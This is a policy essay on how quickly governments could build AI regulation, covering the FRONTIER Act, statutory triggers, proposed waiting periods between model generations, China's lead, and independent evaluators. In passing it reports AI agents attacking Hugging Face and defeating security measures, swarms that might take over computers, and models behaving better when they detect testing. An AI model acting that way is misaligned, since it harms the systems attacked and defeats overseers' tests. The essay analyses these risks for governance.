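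Under the Accord, technology companies promised to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but no court can enforce it. The channel with China could help in an emergency if officials on both sides use it. But four days after the United States announced the channel, Trump said he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* (2026).

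The Super Intelligence Force is a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. He has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 1 February 2027 if the count starts with the announcement. The task force can recommend better ways to respond to incidents, but only under "existing authorities". Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who bring powers and staff from their own agencies. The task force might therefore help the government make better use of its existing powers and staff, but it has no power of its own to stop a developer from running another dangerous test.

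Prosecutors can already charge people who misuse AI, and the Justice Department's task force is meant to organise that work across the department, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department must also advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", so it is unlikely to lobby for a strong regulator.

Federal agencies can act faster where they already have binding powers, as with export controls. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount a scandal that broke on 29 October over Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply China with restricted AI chips. The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November aimed at Chinese developers who rent such chips through data centres abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The department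 didn't have to wait for Congress, and the whole response took 25 days. That figure slightly understates the time it needed, because its agents had spent months investigating the company before the case went to the Justice Department in 2025.

### The Congress of 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 3 November elections. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) confirmed the result from Associated Press race calls. By 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the party's lead at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

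The election result may supply some of the political will that the incidents had not. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But people may oppose data centres because of electricity bills rather than dangerous models. People who voted for the Democrats also did not necessarily want an AI regulator. According to NPR, the cost of living and perceived corruption defined the campaign, and Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026) also emphasises high costs.

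Several proposals are ready, and the most developed is probably the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". In July the government had no such power over internal use.

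A commerce secretary could use the power only if someone told her about the danger in time and she had experts able to judge it. The bill's reporting duties would help warn her, but the expertise would depend on the federal testing institute or on staff borrowed from agencies such as the NSA. Congress could therefore create the power well before anyone could use it competently.

Another proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Most of the other bills would let development continue while the government builds its capacity.

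Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. He said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", though he also expected to make deals. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on those figures the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The necessary cooperation between the parties is already under strain. Democratic representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preserve stricter state laws and require audits of recursive self-improvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Some incoming committee leaders also oppose a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees.

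Supporters might attach an AI clause to a spending or defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Members of Congress are already trying this with restrictions on chip exports. Even if a new Congress sitting from January moved as fast as the one that passed the 1938 drug law, it would not finish until around September 2027, some 14 months after the break-in, and the agency would then still have to hire people.

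### Preparing for the next crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argue that governments should plan around this pattern. They think binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present because the United States and China each put national advantage first. A serious crisis might briefly make agreement possible, but the result would depend on what governments had prepared.

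Three earlier crises differed in how much regulation followed. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had experts and emergency powers, so they acted quickly and later agreed on stricter rules for banks. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain's new cyber security centre had enough expertise to coordinate the response, and the country reformed its emergency planning afterwards. The attack led to little international regulation because no institution had the authority to take charge. COVID-19 did far more damage than WannaCry but did not lead to a strong global system either. Governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice.

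From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting international rules when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, and it falls in a field with respected experts and existing institutions. Three cases chosen for their variety are a weak test, and such conditions are easy to find once the outcomes are known. Still, the conditions fit the events of 2026 fairly well. Mythos threatened computer security, where the United States already had specialist agencies, and an order followed within about two months. The Hugging Face attack did not hurt the major powers equally, and the international response was limited.

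One proposal is to negotiate draft agreements before a crisis and keep them ready. Diplomats did this with a Montreal Protocol amendment covering HFCs, a group of gases that warm the climate. The draft existed for years before governments adopted a version of it in 2016. For AI, the drafts would come in separate parts that negotiators could match to the emergency, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks. This would save time, but a draft written around today's models could go out of date before it was used. Keeping it current would require the same specialists that governments are already struggling to hire.

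Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have formal, funded duties in an emergency. Governments would write emergency powers in advance, including the power to demand data quickly and temporarily restrict a system, and these would come into force when a stated condition is met. Developers would build in ways to shut their systems down. Officials would practise with simulated crises and set up direct lines to their foreign counterparts.

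The emergency powers are the most useful of these proposals and also the easiest to abuse. Winter and Bullock declined to recommend broad ones for that reason. Chatham House would have courts supervise the powers and require openness about their use. Those safeguards seem adequate for an order that pauses one model for a few weeks, if a judge can review it within days. They would be less reassuring if a government could renew the order indefinitely or decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

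### When the first accident cannot be undone

Regulation passed after a crisis can prevent later accidents, but not the first. The 1938 law came too late for people who had already taken Elixir Sulfanilamide, but it could protect everyone else. If the first serious AI accident released an engineered disease, or left people unable to regain control of an AI system, there might be no comparable chance to learn from it.

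Chesterman and Hall (2026), who served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, make a broader case against waiting in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. They argue that building safeguards before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage, and that if governments wait for a crisis before they build serious international institutions, "we will already have failed". That last claim is too sweeping for ordinary harms, since late regulation of cars and power stations still saved many lives, but it is much stronger for irreversible harms.

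Defenders of a crisis-driven approach can reply that small accidents usually come before large ones. The events of 2026 support them up to a point, since Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in gave governments clear warnings without killing anyone. But warnings help only if governments act on them before something worse happens. As an invented example, suppose that one serious accident in ten is irreversible and that accidents are independent. A government that acts after the first accident has a 90% chance of still being in time. If it acts only after the third, the chance falls to 73%. A slow response to early warnings is therefore dangerous even when most accidents are survivable.

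Wilkinson and colleagues don't recommend waiting for a disaster either. They call their approach second-best and would prefer governments to agree beforehand, but they doubt this is possible. Chesterman and Hall are more hopeful. They propose an international AI agency that willing countries could start without the United States or China, building on the existing network of government AI institutes. It would have little power over frontier developers, nearly all of which are American or Chinese, and it might see only the models they chose to share. But it could hire and train people and develop common tests, which no government can do in the first weeks of an emergency.

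## How much time would slowing AI development buy?

A government that can't build a regulator any faster might try to postpone the deadline by slowing AI development. Each month this adds before the deadline gives the government another month to begin.

Slowing AI development would give regulators more time to deal with some problems than others. It would delay the automation of AI research and the arrival of models that are better at hacking, since both depend on new models. But hospitals and banks would keep reorganising their work around the models they already have, so regulators would gain little time to address dependence on AI.

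### What people proposed in 2026

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assessed the letter and followed up with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues). They found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but were less sure how dangerous it would be. If pacing became necessary, they would base it on thresholds for dangerous automation set in advance. Once developers crossed one, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

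OpenAI also stopped some of its own work during the year. It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was so good at hacking, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* recounts. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 28 September it halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

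In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him how a swarm of agents could misbehave. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over computers across the internet. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to improve alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He wanted every frontier company to host outside evaluators and developers in democracies to agree on limits. He also wanted coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

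In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei says Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, though safety researchers may use it during that time. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models.

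Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published their own essay hours later, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raising the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted this measure is hard to compare between companies. The essay specifies no waiting period or role for governments, so it gives no basis for calculating how much time the plan would buy.

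### Six generations of waiting

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calculated how much delay Anthropic's 14-day wait might produce. He supposed that Anthropic would train six more generations of models before it could no longer stop them. If all progress halted during each wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. A 60-day wait would give 360 days (about 12 months), and a 90-day wait would give 540 days (about 18 months).

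The real delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that the previous model makes research three times as fast as people working without AI, and the new one makes it four times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, researchers would do the work of 45 days with the new one. The company would lose 15 days per generation, or 90 days over six generations. If the new model made research twice as fast as the old one did, the total would be 180 days, and it would reach 360 only if all research stopped.

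Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. Their estimate of 126 days is about a third of the simple sum. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, estimated the delay to two other milestones, the automation of AI research and of nearly all office work, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The table gives his medians for these and Gould and Bostock's figures for superintelligence.

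| Wait after each new model | Simple sum over six generations | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 360 to 540 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

These estimates are highly uncertain, and their rough agreement doesn't confirm them, because they all rest on the AI Futures Project's modelling. In a rival model, from ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), the forecast depends heavily on how fast AI gets better at judging which research results have real value. If that judgement improves as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, the model predicts AI that can do nearly all office work in June 2027. If it improves more slowly, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month difference is longer than the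 delay from any of the waits, even by the simple sum.

The six-week training delay may buy even less time. Lifland's modelling suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a company may fall behind its rivals without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. Google, for example, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

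### Compared with the time regulators need

Gould and Bostock's 126 days is a little over four months. China's internet regulator took about that long to turn draft rules on generative AI into binding ones, but it already had the staff and powers it needed. Britain took slightly longer to hire its first AI specialists. Even the 1938 American drug law took about eight months.

The 18 months from the simple sum would have been enough time to put federal screeners in American airports after the September 2001 attacks, but not for the European Central Bank to start supervising banks (28 months) or for the EU to bring the AI Act into force (39 months). Amodei's "extra year or two" is closer to the time legislation takes. California took almost 23 months to get from its first bill on frontier models to the first duties taking effect, under a law that required no inspectors.

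In the first section's example, faster AI progress brought the end of the window forward to 2029, so the government had to start building its inspection office by the end of 2025. A delay of 126 days would move that deadline to early May 2026, which has also passed. A delay of 540 days would move it to late June 2027, leaving a government deciding in December 2026 six months to start. Whether this office can be ready in time therefore depends on whether the modelled delay or the simple sum is closer to the truth.

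A short delay helps a regulator more if it has almost finished preparing. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If slower development had postponed the attack by four months, the Office would have had those powers for more than three months when it happened.

### Is a few months worth having?

Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. After Amodei's September essay, he thought Anthropic was offering to slow to 50, but the 14-day wait persuaded him that the offer was closer to 85. He wants the company to stop the car. He particularly objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt it alone.

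Lifland is less scornful, calling the longer wait a good first step and saying he thinks the 14-day version is useful practice. But the AI Futures Project believes that making the risks very small would take many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with confidence. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

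In July, the project described its preferred outcome in a scenario called "Plan A". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. It would halt frontier development for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put politics and greed aside. Nuclear history supports some of that scepticism, since comprehensive international inspections began about 25 years after the first American proposal.

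If the AI Futures Project is right about how long safety research will take, a few months would be far too short. They could still be valuable if the main danger in 2027 is poor security or careless testing, which companies can improve in that time. In this argument, then, the amount of time gained matters less than the work that remains.

### The lead over China

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, puts the lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts". If the lead is six months and Chinese developers kept their present speed, a 126-day delay would leave the United States about two months ahead, while a delay of one or two years would put it well behind.

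But Chinese developers might slow down too. They learn from American models, in part through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. If American companies held back finished models, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

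This argument is persuasive for delays of a few months. It is weaker for one or two years, because Chinese developers also do original work and would rely on it more the longer they had nothing new to copy. There is also no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian recounts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that when she asked people in Washington, nobody had a clear answer. If the United States always wants a larger lead, it will never feel ready to slow down.

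### Benefits, antitrust law and incumbents

Slowing development would also delay any benefits from the next models. This concern is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, replies that people could keep using today's models, whose benefits they have barely begun to exploit. That is a good answer for office software but less convincing for medical research, where a discovery may depend on a more capable model.

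Antitrust law is another obstacle because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to train models more slowly might look like a violation. Amodei thinks some of the most useful kinds of coordination will need government support for this reason. Altman wrote in September that companies need not wait for an exemption to start making development safer, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He is right about what each company does alone, but a joint limit on training is legally riskier. A waiting period set by statute would avoid most of the problem, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

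Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the leading developers, which have many lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out. This second objection fits the plan's compulsory tests and audits better than its waiting period, because the waiting period holds back the companies with the best models and gives their rivals time to catch up.

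Anthropic's motives are also open to question. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the essay appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading, and that its October prospectus had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month. The shares rose about 16% the day the essay appeared, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. Questions about motive don't change how much time a wait would gain, but they are a reason to have someone outside the company measure it.

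### An enforceable slowdown needs a regulator

Outsiders currently cannot measure the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see the new run begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

Rival developers know just as little about one another. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Since 2025, its safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A company might keep to a 14-day wait on trust, but it is unlikely to accept a 90-day wait for each new generation of models unless someone can check that its competitors are waiting too.

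A legal waiting period would give that job to a public body. Its staff would have to establish when training ended, whether the new model was significantly more capable than the last one, and what the company used it for during the wait. They would also have to watch for developers who could avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant". To do this they would need expertise, legal powers and access to the company's records, which the slowdown was supposed to give governments time to acquire.

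Fist and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though they are more doubtful about pacing and are not certain that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. They say their preferred version will be impossible to carry out unless governments prepare for it now.

Even if the new Congress moved as fast as Congress did on the 1938 drug law, it would not pass the waiting period until around September 2027. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that can do nearly all office work is July 2027, so on that forecast the law would pass two months after the event it was meant to delay. The rival model's later date would leave 17 months for the law to take effect first. Lifland's estimates of the time gained assume that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

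Governments can partly avoid this circular problem by choosing rules that are easier to check. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than have officials decide whether each model is safe enough. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure danger, though they would still need access to see which chips companies were using for research and which they were using to serve customers.

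Existing law can also make a company's statements more reliable. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone some training, though it is otherwise scornful of the company. Congress could require executives to certify the dates of each waiting period under similar penalties, and prosecutors could enforce that requirement with few technical staff. It would deter outright lies, but it would do less to stop companies from defining safety research too broadly. Evaluators working inside the companies could examine such claims more closely, but Mowshowitz finds that developers have so far given them less than the employee-like access they promised.

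### Using the time

In his September essay, Amodei explains that he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

Anthropic says it is using its six weeks to move more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It also says it has set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This work may well make the next model safer, but it does not give any government more staff or legal powers.

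The months gained from a slowdown help regulators only if governments use them to pass laws, hire specialists and develop tests, and a fixed waiting period ends whether or not they have done so. If a slowdown gives governments four more months to act, but ministers delay their decision by four months because the danger seems less urgent, the regulator will be as late as before.

Much of the preparation can begin without a slowdown. Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States give officials a clearer view of automated AI research inside companies, strengthen the government's ability to understand it, and develop technology that would let rivals verify each other's promises. They chose measures that would cost little or still be useful if automated research turned out to be less dangerous than people fear.

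## What makes a regulator quicker to build?

A government that can't postpone the deadline can still try to shorten the lead time. In the simultaneity example, the steps that had to be done in sequence took 36 months, 24 for the law and 12 for the standards that depended on it. Governments and companies have found several ways to speed up such work, though they have had more success with hiring and testing than with legislation.

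### Working in parallel at financial risk

COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known example of overlapped work. Before 2020, the fastest new vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop. Moderna's took just over eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation in the United States.

| Date | Testing | Production |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the genome, and Moderna settles its design two days later | |
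| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | |
| April and May | Second trial begins | The US government commits up to $483 million, and Moderna signs a deal with a large manufacturer |
| 27 July | Final trial of 30,000 people begins | |
| 11 August | | The government orders 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion |
| 16 November | Interim results show 94.5% protection | |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine | Nearly six million doses are ready to ship |

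A company normally waits for the final trial before paying for large-scale production, because most vaccine candidates fail. In 2020 the government took over much of that risk. If Moderna's vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have lost their money and the company would have thrown the doses away, but nobody outside the trials would have received the vaccine. The overlap was safe because it mostly put money at risk. Each larger trial began only after a smaller one produced early safety results, and the FDA still wanted at least two months of follow-up for half the people in the final trial.

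Some of the money was wasted. Merck abandoned both of its vaccines in January 2021, and a factory in Baltimore spoiled up to 15 million doses of another company's vaccine. Quality checks caught the spoiled doses before release. Moderna had advantages that a new regulator would lack. Researchers had worked on its method and on related viruses for years, and the pandemic was spreading so fast that the trial soon had enough infections to compare.

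Britain took a similar financial risk with online safety. In December 2020 it named Ofcom, its existing communications regulator, to enforce a law that Parliament did not pass until October 2023. Ofcom hired staff in the meantime and published its first draft codes two weeks after the law passed. But it then had to consult on them, and companies had no enforceable safety duties until March 2025. Ofcom issued its first fine under the law that October, two years after the law passed. Starting early removed most of the delay from hiring and drafting, but almost none from Parliament or consultation.

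If a regulator hires staff for a bill that then fails, the loss is fairly small. Fifty specialists at £150,000 a year would cost £15 million over two years. A bigger obstacle in the United States is that federal agencies may spend money only on purposes Congress has funded, so they can't simply hire for a law they expect to pass.

### Powers that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also pass a law before anyone needs it and attach a trigger, a condition that, once met, brings a power or duty into force. This lets politicians argue about the law before an emergency, though it doesn't make the law quicker to pass.

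AI developers have adopted a voluntary version, called "if-then commitments". For example, a company might commit that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without certain safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends publishing such commitments while they are still rough, because mature risk management could take decades. He compares them to the first version of a product, which a company improves as it learns. He suggests that critics should worry less about the lack of rigour and more about whether companies keep revising the commitments and eventually settle the open questions.

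Companies can also revise a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in May 2025, it had not published the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024 and that its current policy contained broad thresholds for the fourth level. This is accurate as far as it goes, but it confirms that a company can rewrite the conditions that trigger its commitments as its models approach them.

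A trigger in a statute is harder to rewrite, but it can still be badly chosen. Since 1991, American regulators have had to restrict a bank as its capital falls below set levels, and usually to close it within 90 days of it reaching the lowest level. GAO, the congressional auditor, found in 2011 that these triggers had not prevented widespread losses in the financial crisis, because a bank's capital tends to fall only after the bank is already in trouble. A useful trigger has to give warning before the harm occurs and be hard for companies to manipulate.

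Computing power meets the first requirement well, since a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and Biden's executive order used 10^26. But researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance at predicting text was halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would have fallen about 29-fold during the 39 months it took to pass the AI Act, so a developer could have matched a model at the EU's threshold while staying far below it. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more unremarkable models cross the threshold. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, which helps if its staff know where to set it.

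Triggers based on what a model can do are closer to the harm, but they depend on tests that go out of date, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A trigger could also be based on how far developers have automated their own research. Experts advising California recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much computing power they use for this automation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This measure would track recursive self-improvement more directly than the size of a training run, although companies would have some freedom to decide which work to count.

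Somebody has to collect the data for any measure a regulator uses. Liu, writing about robots, pairs triggers with standard reports on where companies deploy robots and which tasks the robots take over. *Agile AI governance*, by Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, models its approach on disease surveillance, where officials act once cases pass a set level. It gives no measured results for AI, and Banifatemi works for a company that sells monitoring software.

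California's advisers would not use a numerical threshold for the most drastic power, an emergency shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order a model shut down on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. This standard won't go out of date as a number does, but it gives lawyers more to dispute. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The legislature would have to approve the proposal first.

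### Borrowed laws and borrowed staff

An agency that already has the necessary powers doesn't have to wait for a new statute. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. By then, no state's frontier AI law had forced a leading developer to do anything comparable. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials negotiated informally and lifted both restrictions within weeks.

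Ramzanali and Lenhart compare such measures to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline. Each shortcut saves time but makes later work harder until someone rewrites the underlying code. Congress wrote the export laws to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, and they contain no standard for whether a model is safe. When officials settle a case in private, other companies learn little about what the government expects. These are good reasons to replace borrowed powers eventually, but weak reasons to leave them unused in an emergency. California's attorney general acted more openly in November, when he sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A court case creates a public record, but it can take years.

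A regulator can borrow staff more easily than it can borrow laws. An American statute of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profits for up to two years, extendable to four. Since 1989, American bank regulators have been allowed to pay more than the ordinary civil service, much as the British government did when it hired for its AI institute. Biden's executive order of October 2023 began a drive to recruit AI specialists, and a year later the White House counted more than 250 across the government.

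A regulator that hires quickly can soon lose its recruits. In early 2025, the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of recent recruits across the government, because new employees had the least protection. An expert on loan from industry who expects to return to a developer may hesitate to anger it. Borrowing staff also doesn't increase the number of specialists, so if every agency borrows from the same few universities and non-profits, the first agency fills its posts quickly and the others wait.

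### Private evaluators under public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way around the hiring problem in *Regulatory Markets*. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private firms to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. The firms would write the detailed rules, pay market salaries and compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed. In principle, this shortens the time needed to hire specialists and write standards.

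Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to compare regulators. It would be much harder for catastrophes, because a lax regulator and a strict one might both have perfect records until a catastrophe happened.

California has adopted part of the idea. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025, and Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. These organizations must have enough technical expertise and be operationally independent of the company they assess. That company may pay them at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Nine days after signing the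 bill, Newsom brought the deadline forward to 1 May 2027. His order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), refers to AI agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security measures. The order cut eight months from the timetable, but the new deadline still falls 26 months after the bill was introduced, and the state cannot begin approving organizations until then.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, from 2029 they must register before they can sell these audits. They may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for ten years.

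Neither law creates a regulatory market in Hadfield and Clark's sense, because neither requires a developer to hire anyone. Instead, they encourage audits by making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. Illinois, by contrast, will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

In November, a panel of four experts, including Hadfield, advised California to require testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wanted the state to consider assigning the evaluators itself. A METR staff member told state senators that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to get more work, CalMatters reports. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before 2008, when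 the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. Assigning evaluators would remove much of that pressure, but the state would need officials who could tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a national body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Altman and Elon Musk praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. FINRA's history offers some evidence that such a body can be set up quickly. Congress authorised self-regulation by brokers in June 1938, and FINRA's predecessor registered with the government about 13 months later.

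But Congress had created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) four years before that, and an association of brokers already existed to take on the work. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that FINRA enforces federal law as well as its own rules, and that the SEC must approve those rules. Even so, the campaign group Better Markets, which they cite, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI body founded today would have no equivalent of the SEC overseeing it. It could probably hire quickly and write standards, but its members could ignore a penalty or leave unless Congress passed a law to stop them.

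### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Developers can give outside evaluators access without waiting for a law. In his September essay, Amodei promised to host independent evaluators at Anthropic permanently. He also argued that companies should set standards together in the meantime because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Five weeks later, six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. By contrast, the EU's AI Office could not demand access to a model until more than two years after it opened.

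Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about its systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged documents and details of how the models are built remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove certain categories of information, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

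METR has been willing to criticise its host. In May, before it had this access, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated AI research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the assessment. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and too vaguely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

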